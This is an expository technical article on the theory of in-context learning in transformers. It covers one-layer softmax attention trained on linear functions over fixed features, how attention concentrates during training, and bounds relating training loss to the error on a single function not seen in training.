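# In-context learning of functions never seen in training, and what convergence guarantees say about test error

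## The question and the setting in which it is studied

In-context learning is the ability of a sequence model to carry out a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The prompt consists of the examples and the question that follows them. A small prompt might contain three pairs of numbers, 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 4 → 11, followed by the number 3 as the question. The rule f(x) = 2x + 3 fits these pairs and gives 9. A second prompt might contain 1 → 4, 2 → 1 and 4 → −5, again followed by 3. The rule f(x) = 7 − 3x fits these pairs and gives −2. A model that learns in context has to return 9 for the first prompt and −2 for the second with the same weights.

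So the weights can't store the answer, or even the rule. They have to encode a procedure that takes some pairs and a query (the last input, whose label the prompt withholds) and returns a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the examples to temporary training data, and a single pass through the network to a learning procedure for the task at hand.

Three pairs never determine a function, because infinitely many curves pass through the points of the first prompt and take different values at 3. The answer 9 is right only if the function is a straight line, and a model can get that assumption only from its training or its architecture. This raises two questions. When do the predictions stay accurate for functions that never occurred in training? And what does a proof that training converges imply about the squared error on one such function?

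### Training on random functions

Garg and colleagues turned the first question into a controlled experiment in 2022. Most of the theory since then has kept their protocol, which Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, set out as follows:

1. Draw a target function f at random from some class. The usual choice is the linear functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a random weight vector and ⟨w, x⟩ multiplies w and x entry by entry and adds up the results.
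2. Draw N inputs and a query independently from a fixed input distribution.
3. Compute the labels y₁ = f(x₁), …, y_N = f(x_N) and form the prompt (x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N, x_query).
4. Compare the model's prediction with f(x_query), and change the weights so as to reduce the squared difference, averaged over functions and prompts.

After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and tests the model on prompts from freshly drawn functions.

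The main finding of 2022 was that trained models can learn functions in context that they never saw in training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) recount in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that models trained on linear functions made predictions very close to those of ordinary least squares, the standard method of choosing the linear function with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Models trained on small neural networks or decision trees also learned those classes in context.

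Zhang and colleagues also defined the idea formally. A model in-context learns a class of functions up to error η if, for every ε > 0, its expected loss is at most η + ε for all sufficiently long prompts. The expectation is over functions as well as inputs. The allowance η covers models that are too simple for the class, and cases where no model could reach zero error. Ordinary least squares would count as an in-context learner of linear functions under this definition. A trained transformer is unusual because its procedure came from minimising a loss over random prompts rather than from a person writing it down.

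*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) describes two main schools of thought about what procedure the trained model carries out. One looks for a known learning algorithm, such as least squares or gradient descent, inside the network. The other treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the training distribution. Such a reasoner weighs the functions that training could have produced by how well they fit the prompt. The two accounts can make nearly the same predictions on test functions that resemble the training functions. Their predictions differ on functions that training could never have produced, because least squares handles any linear function equally well, while a Bayesian reasoner gives no weight to functions its prior rules out.

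There is evidence that the trained models do not implement least squares. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) studied the same linear problem and, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), found that the models fail once the distribution of prompts shifts, which an implementation of least squares should not do. Matching an algorithm's output on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model implements the algorithm.

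### One attention layer

The models in these experiments are transformers, networks made up largely of attention layers. An attention layer lets each item in a sequence draw information from the others, in proportions that depend on how well the items match. In its general form, the layer has three trained matrices. The key and query matrices together set the proportions, and the value matrix determines what information is passed.

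Proofs about training need something simpler. Huang and colleagues use a single layer and write each example as a column with the input x_i on top and the label y_i underneath; the query's column has a zero in place of its label. They merge the key and query matrices and keep only the block that acts on inputs, a matrix Q. They fix the value matrix so that it passes on labels and nothing else, and they mask the query's own column so that it can't draw on itself. What remains is

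$$
a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top Q\, x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_j^\top Q\, x_{\text{query}})}, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, y_i .
$$

The number $x_i^\top Q\, x_{\text{query}}$ measures how well example i matches the query, and training changes only Q. The softmax exponentiates these numbers to make them positive, then divides by their sum so that the results add up to one. The result $a_i$ is the attention score of example i, and the prediction is the average of the labels weighted by these scores.

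Huang and colleagues justify this seemingly drastic restriction by showing that, in their setting, the lowest loss the restricted form can achieve is already exponentially small in the number of distinct inputs, so the general form could barely lower it further.

To illustrate the formula, consider a prompt with three examples whose inputs are v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1, 0) and v₃ = (0, 0, 1). Let the target function be f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with w = (5, 2, −1), so the labels are 5, 2 and −1. Let the query be v₁, so the correct answer is 5, and let Q be a multiple c of the identity matrix. The match with the query is c for the first example and 0 for the other two.

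| c | Score of v₁ | Score of v₂ | Score of v₃ | Prediction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 4.04 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 4.94 | 0.004 |

At c = 0, where Huang and colleagues start training, the layer returns the plain average of the labels. As c grows, nearly all the weight moves to the example that shares the query's input, and the prediction approaches that example's label.

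The scores do not depend on the labels. A different function on the same inputs would therefore change the prediction but not the proportions, which is the basic reason to hope that the layer will work on functions not seen in training.

The formula is also limited because a weighted average can't leave the range of the values it averages. If the query in the opening prompt were 6, the straight line would give 15, but the largest label there is 11, so no choice of Q could produce the right answer. The simplest theoretical models avoid this problem by drawing every input, including the query, from a fixed list of K vectors called features. In a long enough prompt, the query's feature will almost certainly have appeared already with its label.

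### Four senses of "unseen"

Papers on this subject often claim accurate predictions on "unseen" functions or tasks, but "unseen" can describe at least four situations. Suppose a model was trained on the functions f(x) = ax, with slopes a between 1 and 2 and inputs between 0 and 1.

| Sense | Test function | Test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New draw from the training distribution | slope 1.37, which happened not to come up | between 0 and 1 |
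| Outside the support, same class | slope −5 | between 0 and 1 |
| Another class | f(x) = x² | between 0 and 1 |
| Familiar function, new inputs | slope 1.37 | between 10 and 11 |

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of things it can produce. A slope of −5 lies outside the training support even though the function is still linear.

The original protocol tests the model on a newly drawn function. How demanding this test is depends on how many functions the model was trained on. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes testing on new functions from testing on the exact functions used in training. A model that had only memorised a finite list of functions could do well on those and badly on all others.

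Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on functions outside the training support. They trained the models on linear functions whose weight vectors came from one part of a sphere, then tested them on functions with weight vectors from the rest of it. Azizian and Hasan point out that, under their own theory, a model can perform well on new functions from the training distribution and still perform poorly when the distribution shifts, as it does in this experiment.

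When test functions come from a different class than the training functions, the standard of success may have to change. Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer model on linear functions, then analysed test prompts from functions that could be nonlinear. They compared the model with the best linear predictor, because a procedure suited to linear functions can hardly be expected to reproduce nonlinear ones. Failures on other function classes are also common in experiments.

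In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the distribution of functions the same but replaced the training features with different ones. In some cases, the one-layer softmax model then did no better than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that their model, which has no softmax, tolerates several kinds of shift but not a shift in the inputs.

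The boundaries between the four also depend on the inputs. If every input is one of K orthonormal features (vectors of length one at right angles to each other), then only a function's K values f(v₁), …, f(v_K) matter. The linear function whose weight vector w is the sum of the terms f(v_k)v_k has the same K values. So on these inputs every nonlinear function equals a linear one, and "another class" becomes "same class". A theorem about nonlinear functions on a short list of features may therefore be less of an advance over the linear case than it sounds.

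### What a convergence guarantee covers

The training loss in most of this work is half the expected squared error,

$$
L(Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(x_{\text{query}})\right)^2\right],
$$

where the expectation runs over the random function, the random examples and the random query. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that gradient descent, the method of repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, brings L within a stated distance of its minimum in a stated number of steps.

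Huang and colleagues proved a convergence guarantee for linear functions on K orthonormal features that occur about equally often. If the prompts are long enough and the accuracy ε is not too small relative to K, gradient descent from Q = 0 brings the loss within ε of its minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially in K and 1/ε. This is a significant result because the loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle have stalled at a poor solution.

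In ordinary machine learning, the gap between training loss and test error comes from training on a finite sample. In this theorem, gradient descent runs on the expected loss, so there is no such gap, and the average squared test error on new draws from the training distribution is 2L. The gap returns when training uses a finite set of functions, and bounding it then requires a separate statistical argument.

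A user with one function wants to know the error on that function, and an average over functions does not provide it. Suppose the loss has fallen to 0.01, so that the average squared error is 0.02. The model might have a squared error of about 0.02 on every function, or it might have no error on 99 functions in every 100 and a squared error of 2 on the remaining one.

Outside the support, the training loss alone puts no limit on the error. The earlier example with slopes between 1 and 2 shows this when the labels have no noise and no input is zero. Model A divides the first label by the first input to get the slope, then multiplies the query by that slope. Model B does the same but first replaces any slope below 1 by 1 and any slope above 2 by 2. Both have zero training loss, so no theorem about the value of the loss can distinguish them. On a function with slope −5 and the query 1, model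 A returns −5, which is correct, while model B returns 1, for a squared error of 36. Model B is close to what a Bayesian with the training distribution as prior would do, so the example isn't contrived.

A claim about one unseen function therefore requires information about which solution gradient descent reaches, as well as how low the loss gets. Huang and colleagues provide such information in the second part of their theorem, which states that, with high probability over the examples in the prompt, nearly all of the query's attention goes to examples that share its feature. They use this to argue that the trained layer also predicts well for weight vectors outside the training support. In *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Li, Duan and Liang (2025) explicitly conclude that once the training loss is of order ε², the squared error on a given function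 from their class is also of order ε², whether or not that function occurred in training.

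## Linear functions on a fixed set of features: what training does to attention

Huang and colleagues track the matrix Q through training, one gradient step at a time, to find where the query's attention ends up. Their setting is simple enough that a reader can do much of the calculation by hand.

The example inputs and the query are drawn independently from K orthonormal features, with probability p_k for feature v_k. The weight vector w of each prompt's linear function comes from a distribution with mean zero and identity covariance, so the values f(v₁), …, f(v_K) each have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated. The labels have no noise. The model is the softmax layer introduced above, and gradient descent starts from Q = 0 with step size η.

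Examples that share a feature also share a label, so only their combined attention matters. The attention score of feature k is the sum of the scores of all examples with that feature, and the prediction follows from these K numbers:

$$
\mathrm{Attn}_k = \sum_{i:\, x_i = v_k} a_i, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Attn}_k\, f(v_k).
$$

Attention concentration means that Attn_k approaches 1 whenever the query is v_k. The attention scores add up to 1, so the others approach 0, and the prediction approaches f(v_k).

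### The loss in terms of attention scores

Suppose the query is v_k. The prediction error is (Attn_k − 1) f(v_k) plus the sum of Attn_m f(v_m) over the other features. Because the function values are uncorrelated with variance one, the expected square of this error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$
(1 - \mathrm{Attn}_k)^2 + \sum_{m \neq k} \mathrm{Attn}_m^2 .
$$

The training loss is half of this quantity, averaged over prompts and queries. The first term penalizes too little attention to the right feature, the second penalizes attention to wrong ones, and neither depends on the function itself.

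The second term also depends on how the misplaced attention is spread. It is 0.81 if 0.9 of the attention goes to a single wrong feature, but only 0.09 if the same 0.9 is spread evenly over nine wrong features, because an average of unrelated labels varies less than a single label. This explains the odd early behaviour of training when one feature is much more common than the rest.

### What one gradient step changes

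For a query v_k, two kinds of numbers determine the scores. The own match $A_k = v_k^\top Q v_k$ measures how well the query matches examples with its own feature. The cross match $B_{k,n} = v_n^\top Q v_k$ measures how well it matches examples with another feature v_n. All of them start at zero. Huang and colleagues show that each gradient step adds ηα_k to A_k and ηβ_{k,n} to B_{k,n}, where

$$
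\alpha_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\, \mathrm{Attn}_k \Big(\sum_{m \neq k} \mathrm{Attn}_m^2 + (1 - \mathrm{Attn}_k)^2\Big)\Big],
$$

$$
\beta_{k,n} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\, \mathrm{Attn}_n \Big(\sum_{m \neq k} \mathrm{Attn}_m^2 - \mathrm{Attn}_n - \mathrm{Attn}_k (1 - \mathrm{Attn}_k)\Big)\Big].
$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the query is v_k and 0 otherwise. So only prompts with the query v_k change the matches for v_k, and the model learns each feature separately, at a speed proportional to how often that feature is the query.

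Every factor in α_k is zero or positive, so the own match A_k never falls. Intuitively, raising A_k moves attention from all the wrong features to the right one, which shrinks every term of the loss.

Raising a cross match draws attention toward v_n, a wrong feature, and away from v_k, the right one, but it also draws attention away from the other wrong features. The sign of β_{k,n} depends on which effect is larger.

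At the start, with equally common features and a long prompt, every feature has a score of about 1/K. Substituting this into the formulas gives α_k = (K − 1)/K³ and β_{k,n} = −1/K³. The own match therefore rises K − 1 times as fast as each cross match falls, which is 99 times as fast with 100 features.

That ratio follows from the softmax, whose scores don't change when the same number is added to every match. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and gradient descent never moves along it, so A_k and its K − 1 cross matches add up to zero throughout training. When A_k increases, the cross matches decrease by the same total amount, split equally among them if the features are equally common.

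### Equally common features: two phases

The speed of learning changes a lot during training. The table below shows this for a layer with K = 100 features, in the idealised case where every feature appears equally often in every prompt. The lead is the difference between the own match and a cross match.

| Score of the query's own feature | Lead of the own match | Average squared error | Rise of the own match per step, divided by η |
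| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.33 | 3.9 | 0.45 | 0.0015 |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.0013 |
| 0.90 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Learning starts slowly because the right feature gets only a hundredth of the attention, and the gradient is proportional to that share. As the share grows, so does the gradient, and learning speeds up. Near the end, the gradient shrinks because little error is left to correct.

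Huang and colleagues divide training at the point where A_k reaches log K, which is about 4.6 for 100 features. In the first phase, A_k rises by at least order η/K² per step, so it reaches log K within order K² log K / η steps. By then, the query's own feature has a fixed fraction of the attention, however large K is. In the idealised case above, that fraction is about a half.

In the second phase, the own match keeps rising and all the cross matches fall. While the squared shortfall (1 − Attn_k)² remains above order ε, A_k rises by at least order ηε/K per step. It has a distance of order log(K/√ε) left to rise, so the phase lasts at most order K log(K/√ε) / (ηε) steps. This second term dominates once ε is well below 1/K, and reaching a loss ten times smaller then takes roughly ten times as many steps.

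The proof uses induction to handle a circularity, since the scores depend on the matches and the matches change at rates set by the scores. The induction hypothesis is that the cross matches have stayed smaller than A_k by a factor of order K. This gives bounds on the scores and the gradient, which imply that the hypothesis still holds after the next step.

Features reach their targets at different times, so one that finishes early could in principle drift away while the others catch up. The last part of the proof rules this out by showing that the early feature's own match still can't fall and its cross matches still can't rise.

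The theorem guarantees that the loss is within ε of its minimum after a number of steps equal to the sum of the two durations. It also bounds how far attention is from full concentration at that point. If the query is v_k, then (1 − Attn_k)² is at most of order ε, except on a fraction of prompts that is exponentially small in a power of K.

With ε = 0.0001, for example, the score for the query's own feature is below 1 by an amount on the order of 0.01. The exceptional prompts are those in which some features appear in far more examples than others.

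### One common feature and many rare ones

Real data are rarely balanced, so Huang and colleagues also study the case where v₁ has a fixed probability, such as one half, and each other feature has a probability of order 1/K. Here they track the loss separately for each query feature, because the overall average could be small even when the loss on a rare feature is large.

The loss for every feature provably comes within ε of its minimum, but the number of steps this takes differs greatly between the common feature and the rare ones. The common feature takes at most on the order of log(1/√ε) / (ηε) steps, regardless of K. The bound for the rare features has the same order as in the balanced case, so it grows with K.

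An untrained layer spreads its attention evenly over the examples. Since a fixed fraction of them contain the common feature v₁, that fraction of the attention is already on v₁ before training. When the query is v₁, training can therefore skip the slow initial phase and begin in the final phase.

The same untrained layer does badly when the query is a rare feature. Suppose three features have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the prompt contains them in these proportions. The expected squared error before training is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06 if the query is v₁, and 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.46 if it is v₂. The second error is larger than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

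The gradient formulas give the first changes for the query v₂. Its match with itself rises by 0.0146η, and its match with v₁ falls by 0.0192η. Its match with v₃ rises by 0.0046η, even though v₃ is also a wrong answer, because the largest avoidable part of the error comes from relying heavily on v₁, and moving attention to any other feature reduces that error.

With many rare features, this becomes a sequence of four phases. The durations below are upper bounds with constant factors left out.

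| Phase | What changes for a rare query v_k | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The match with the common feature falls to about −0.49 log K, and the own match stays near zero | K^1.98 log K / η |
| 2 | The fall nearly stops, and the own match rises to about 0.5 log K | K² log K / η |
| 3 | The own match rises quickly to log K, and its feature gains a fixed share of the attention | K^1.5 log K / η |
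| 4 | The own feature's score approaches 1 | K log(K/√ε) / (ηε) |

Phase 1 starts because the common feature's score is large. Its match initially falls at a rate of order 1/K, while the own match rises at a rate of only order 1/K².

The gradient on the match with v₁, the common feature, shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of that feature's score. It falls to the size of the gradient on the own match when the score is of order 1/√K, or around 1% for 10,000 features. By then the match with v₁ has fallen to about −½ log K, which explains the 0.49 in the table, where the boundary is set slightly to one side of one half. If the match with v₁ fell any further, its gradient would be the smaller of the two, so the own match starts to change faster and phase 2 begins.

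Phases 3 and 4 resemble the balanced case. The own match grows faster as it gets larger, until it has a fixed share of the attention. Learning then slows as the remaining error shrinks.

The boundaries between the phases are sharp only for enormous K. In phase 1, for example, the proof keeps the own match smaller than log K by a factor of K^0.02, which doesn't reach 2 until K is about 10¹⁵. For realistic numbers of features, the phases should overlap, so the order of events is a safer prediction than the exponents.

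Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who only needs the common features could stop training early. The same finding also means that a layer that already works very well on common queries may still be worse than useless on rare ones.

### Simulations with three features

The version of Huang and colleagues' paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 includes simulations with three features in 16 dimensions, prompts with 60 examples, and normally distributed weight vectors. The features were equally likely in one run and had probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the other.

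The simulated network was more complex than the one in the theorem, with an attention layer that fed into a small neural network with normalisation and a final linear layer. Huang and colleagues trained it for 400 passes over 300 random prompts with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

In the balanced run, the errors for the three features fell together. In the unbalanced run, the error for the common feature fell almost to zero early on, while the errors for the two rare features fluctuated at first and reached zero much later. By the end of both runs, nearly all attention went to examples with the same feature as the query.

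In the attention maps from the unbalanced run, attention from the query v₂ to v₁ fell between passes 10 and 100, while attention to v₃ rose. This matches the calculation above. Huang and colleagues point out that if growth in v₂'s own match had been driving the change, attention to v₃ would have fallen too. By pass 150 the score of v₂ was rising and the other two were falling, and by pass 400 attention had concentrated on v₂.

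This is decent evidence that the mechanism still appears with a different optimiser and some extra layers. It is weaker evidence about prediction error, because a probability of 0.1 leaves only about 30 training prompts for each rare query, so a flexible network could fit some of them individually. Three features are also far too few to test how training time grows with K.

### Prompt length and the other assumptions

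The layer can only copy labels that are in the prompt. When the query's feature is missing from the examples, the attention score for that feature is zero whatever Q is, and the expected squared error is at least 1 + 1/(K − 1). This is slightly worse than predicting zero, because the attention weights must sum to one even when no example has the query's feature.

If all features are equally likely, the chance that a particular feature is missing from N examples is (1 − 1/K)^N.

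| Features K | Examples N | Chance that the query's feature is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 | about 3 in 10 trillion |
| 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

With 100 features and 100 examples, training cannot bring the average squared error below about 0.37. A convergence guarantee would be nearly useless here, because the loss could be within ε of its minimum while the predictions were still poor. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the number of examples, N, to be at least polynomial in the number of features, K, which makes the minimum exponentially small.

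The proof takes N to be much larger than K³, which is probably more than the mechanism needs. The last row of the table shows that a missing feature is already unlikely when N exceeds K by a moderate factor. The cube comes from a stricter requirement, that the counts of all K features stay close to their expected values at the same time, and from the particular inequality the proof uses to ensure this. For three equally likely features, the inequality requires more than 540 examples, although the simulations worked with 60.

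The theorem rests on several other assumptions:

- The labels have no noise, so one matching example is as good as fifty. With noisy labels, the layer would average over the matching examples, and some error would remain even with perfect concentration.
- Each step uses the exact gradient of the expected loss.
- The target ε can't be too small: log(1/ε) must be much smaller than a power of log K.
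- The weight matrices have the restricted form. Its low minimum loss doesn't show that gradient descent on unrestricted matrices would end up at the same solution.
- The features are orthonormal. The authors expect that their analysis extends to inputs that are combinations of K basis features, but they leave the effect of correlations between features to future work.

Huang and colleagues say they give the first rigorous analysis of how softmax attention develops during training for in-context learning. Later work has relaxed some of their conditions. Li and colleagues, for instance, drop the restriction to linear functions. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) instead shows that softmax attention over a long prompt behaves much like linear attention, which omits the softmax, and uses this to carry over results already proved for linear attention.

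Training has been harder to analyze in networks with more than one layer. Apart from its own results, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites only two analyses of how softmax attention trains in such networks, both for data generated by discrete causal graphs.

### Functions outside the training support

Huang and colleagues derive their claim about weight vectors outside the training support directly from attention concentration. If the inputs come from the same distribution as before and the query is v_k, then

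$$
\hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \mathrm{Attn}_k \langle w, v_k\rangle + \sum_{m \neq k} \mathrm{Attn}_m \langle w, v_m\rangle \approx \langle w, v_k \rangle
$$

with high probability over the examples, whatever w is.

The argument is sound because the scores don't depend on the labels. The condition on the training functions is also weaker than it may look, because training depends on w only through its covariance. Any two distributions with mean zero and identity covariance therefore lead to the same Q at every step.

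With three features in three dimensions, training on six functions can be enough for the layer to handle every linear function on those features. Each of the six has the value √3 or −√3 on one feature and 0 on the other two, and all six are equally likely. Their weight vectors have mean zero and identity covariance, so the layer ends up with the same Q as it would after training on normally distributed weights.

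A more flexible model might learn a shortcut from the same six functions. After one nonzero label on v₁, it could infer that the function is zero on v₂ and v₃, and answer 0 for those queries without looking for a matching example. This shortcut would have no training error but would fail on almost every other function. The restricted layer can't learn it, because its scores don't depend on the labels. With unrestricted key and query matrices, they could, so the robustness to new functions that the theorem proves depends a good deal on the restricted architecture.

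The simulations don't test this claim. A normal distribution gives some probability to every region of the space, so no weight vector lies outside its support.

As further support, Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Yadlowsky and others (2023) on transformers about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, which suggest that in-context learning depends closely on how well the training data cover the test cases. This finding fits the theorem's claim about features, since each feature must appear in training. It lends little support to the claim about functions, which is that the training data don't need to cover the functions used at test time.

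According to the paper, a trained model should cope with new functions but need further training when the inputs change. The poor results that Deng and colleagues found after replacing the features support this.

The error in the formula's approximation also depends on the size of the function's values. If 0.01 of the attention stays on a wrong feature where the function equals 1,000, that feature alone adds 10 to the prediction. The training distribution has variance one on every feature, so such large values hardly ever affect the training loss, but a function outside the support can take them.

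## From training loss to the error on one unseen function

For a linear function, the attention layer returns the function's exact value at an input slightly different from the query. The prediction is a weighted average of the labels ⟨w, x_i⟩, which equals ⟨w, x̄⟩, where x̄ is the average of the inputs with the same weights. If 97% of the attention goes to the query's feature v₁ and 1% to each of v₂, v₃ and v₄, the layer in effect evaluates the function at 0.97v₁ + 0.01v₂ + 0.01v₃ + 0.01v₄ instead of at v₁.

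The error on a given function therefore depends on how far x̄ lies from the query and how quickly the function changes between them. The training loss measures the distance, and the weight vector w determines the rate of change. Together, the loss and w bound the error on any single function, whether or not it appeared in training.

### Deriving the bound

The setting is the same as before, with K orthonormal features, labels without noise, and training weight vectors with mean zero and identity covariance. For a query v_k, let u be the difference between the averaged input and the query:

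$$
u = \sum_{m=1}^{K} \mathrm{Attn}_m v_m - v_k = \sum_{m \neq k} \mathrm{Attn}_m v_m - (1 - \mathrm{Attn}_k)\, v_k, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(v_k) = \langle w, u \rangle .
$$

The vector u depends on Q and the inputs, but not on w, because the labels do not enter the attention scores. The rest of the argument relies on this.

First, average over the training functions. Since u stays the same as w varies, the expectation applies to w alone:

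$$
\mathbb{E}_w\left[\langle w, u\rangle^2\right] = u^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[w w^\top\right] u = \|u\|^2 .
$$

Let L_k be the training loss averaged over only the prompts whose query is v_k. It equals half the mean of ‖u‖². Huang and colleagues use the same expression in their proof. When the features are orthonormal, it expands into the sum of squared attention scores from the previous section.

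Next, fix one function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so ⟨w, u⟩² ≤ ‖w‖²‖u‖². Averaging over prompts gives

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(v_k)\right)^2\right] \le \|w\|^2 L_k .
$$

For a fixed function, half the expected squared error at a query is at most ‖w‖² times the training loss at that query. We only need to include the part of w that acts on the features, so ‖w‖² can be taken as f(v₁)² + … + f(v_K)². We call this inequality the norm bound.

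The norm bound follows from the layer's formula and holds for any Q, regardless of training. The convergence theorem guarantees that the loss is small after training. Together, these results let us replace the approximation sign in Huang and colleagues' claim about unseen functions with an inequality that bounds the error explicitly.

The same algebra shows how the error varies across the training functions. If w is normally distributed and the scores are fixed, ⟨w, u⟩ is normally distributed too. About 68% of functions then have a squared error below the average, and 1% have one above 6.6 times the average.

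### A bound from the gaps between values

The norm bound can be very loose when there are many features. A function that takes only the values 1 and −1 on 100 features has ‖w‖² = 100, although none of its values is large.

A different rearrangement helps. The attention scores add up to 1, so Li and colleagues rewrite the error as a sum of differences between function values:

$$
\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(v_k) = \sum_{m \neq k} \mathrm{Attn}_m \left(f(v_m) - f(v_k)\right).
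$$

The misplaced attention, 1 − Attn_k, multiplies differences no larger than G, the largest gap between f(v_k) and any other value of f. The squared error is therefore at most (1 − Attn_k)²G² (the gap bound). For the function with values 1 and −1, G² is 4, so the bound has a factor of 4 instead of 100.

The gap bound can be smaller than the norm bound by a factor of order K, but it can also be nearly twice as large. The latter happens, for example, when the function is 1 at the query, −1 on one other feature and 0 on many more, and the misplaced attention is evenly spread.

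### A worked example

If K = 4, the query is on the first feature, and the scores are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, then the average squared error over the training functions is ‖u‖² = 0.03² + 3 × 0.01² = 0.0012.

Let the new function have the values 3, −1, 2 and 0. The prediction is 0.97 × 3 + 0.01 × (−1 + 2 + 0) = 2.92, so the squared error is 0.08² = 0.0064. The norm bound is (9 + 1 + 4 + 0) × 0.0012 = 0.0168, and the gap bound is 0.03² × 4² = 0.0144.

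The table compares this with other functions, and with a layer that spreads its attention uniformly.

| Attention | Function values | Prediction | Squared error | Norm bound | Gap bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | 3, −1, 2, 0 | 2.92 | 0.0064 | 0.0168 | 0.0144 |
| Concentrated | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2.88 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Concentrated | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0432 | 0 |
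| Concentrated | 300, −100, 200, 0 | 292 | 64 | 168 | 144 |
| Uniform | 3, −1, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 10.5 | 9 |

The second row is the worst case. Its values are proportional to the entries of u, so both bounds hold with equality, and no smaller multiple of the loss would bound the error for every function.

The fourth row multiplies the original function by 100, which multiplies the squared error by 10,000 but leaves the relative error at 2.7%. So a user whose values are much larger than those in training would do better to rescale the labels first.

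The guarantee for a single function is weaker than the guarantee for the average, even when the function has a typical norm. Under the training distribution, ‖w‖² averages K over functions, where K is the number of features, so the norm bound for a typical function is K times the average squared error. With 100 features and an average squared error of 0.0002, the bound is 0.02.

### One query, one prompt

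The convergence theorem for balanced features bounds the overall loss L, which averages L_k over the queries. With K equally likely features, a single L_k can be as large as K times L. For example, with 100 features and L = 0.01, the layer could have zero loss on 99 queries and L_k = 1 on the last, the same loss as if it gave all its attention to one wrong feature.

Deng and colleagues rule this out by training until every feature's contribution to the loss is at most ε/K, which they note is stricter than requiring a total loss below ε. In their symmetric setting, all features reach the target at the same time, so the extra factor of K never arises. Huang and colleagues also avoid it, because their result on attention concentration covers each feature separately. The factor is also unnecessary if only the average error over random queries matters, because half the expected squared error is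 at most ‖w‖²L.

The norm bound also applies to an average over prompts. By Markov's inequality, at most one prompt in ten can have a squared error more than ten times the bound on the expected squared error. The gap bound can give a guarantee for a particular prompt when it is used with that prompt's attention scores.

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. The example labels can contain independent noise, which adds the same amount to the expected squared error on every function, so the norm bound still holds with ‖w‖² replaced by max(‖w‖², 1). For linear functions, the features also need not be orthonormal, because the prediction is still the function's value at the averaged input. Without orthonormality, however, ‖u‖² no longer separates into squared attention scores, and the loss may be much harder to reduce.

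### When the training functions are uneven

The identity covariance matters more. In general, let S be the second-moment matrix of the training functions, whose entries are the averages of f(v_i)f(v_j). The loss at query v_k is then half the mean of uᵀSu. This is at least half the mean of ‖u‖² times λ, the smallest eigenvalue of S, so

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(v_k)\right)^2\right] \le \frac{\|w\|^2}{\lambda}\, L_k .
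$$

A small eigenvalue means the training functions hardly vary in some direction, so the layer can have large errors in that direction while adding little to the training loss.

For example, suppose there are three features and every value has variance one in training, but f(v₁) and f(v₂) have a correlation of 0.98, while f(v₃) is uncorrelated with both. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.02. Consider a layer that doesn't distinguish v₁ from v₂ and splits its attention evenly between them when the query is v₁. Its average squared error in training is 0.01. On a function with the values 1, −1 and 0, it predicts 0 instead of 1, so its squared error is 1. This equals the bound, which is 2 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 1.

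If the correlation is 1, every training function has f(v₁) = f(v₂), so the training functions no longer span the space. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero, and the bound gives no guarantee. The same layer now has zero training error but still has a squared error of 1 on the new function.

This weakness affects the trained model, not just the proof. If v₁ and v₂ are equally common and always share a value in training, then for the query v₁ the gradient raises the match with v₁ and the match with v₂ by the same amount. Gradient descent from Q = 0 therefore never separates them, and its solution fails on the new function.

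A singular S is harmless if the only direction missing from the training functions is the one that adds a constant to all of a function's values. The entries of u add up to zero, so adding a constant does not change the error.

Training depends on the functions only through S, so their spread matters. Many nearly identical functions may be worse than a few varied ones.

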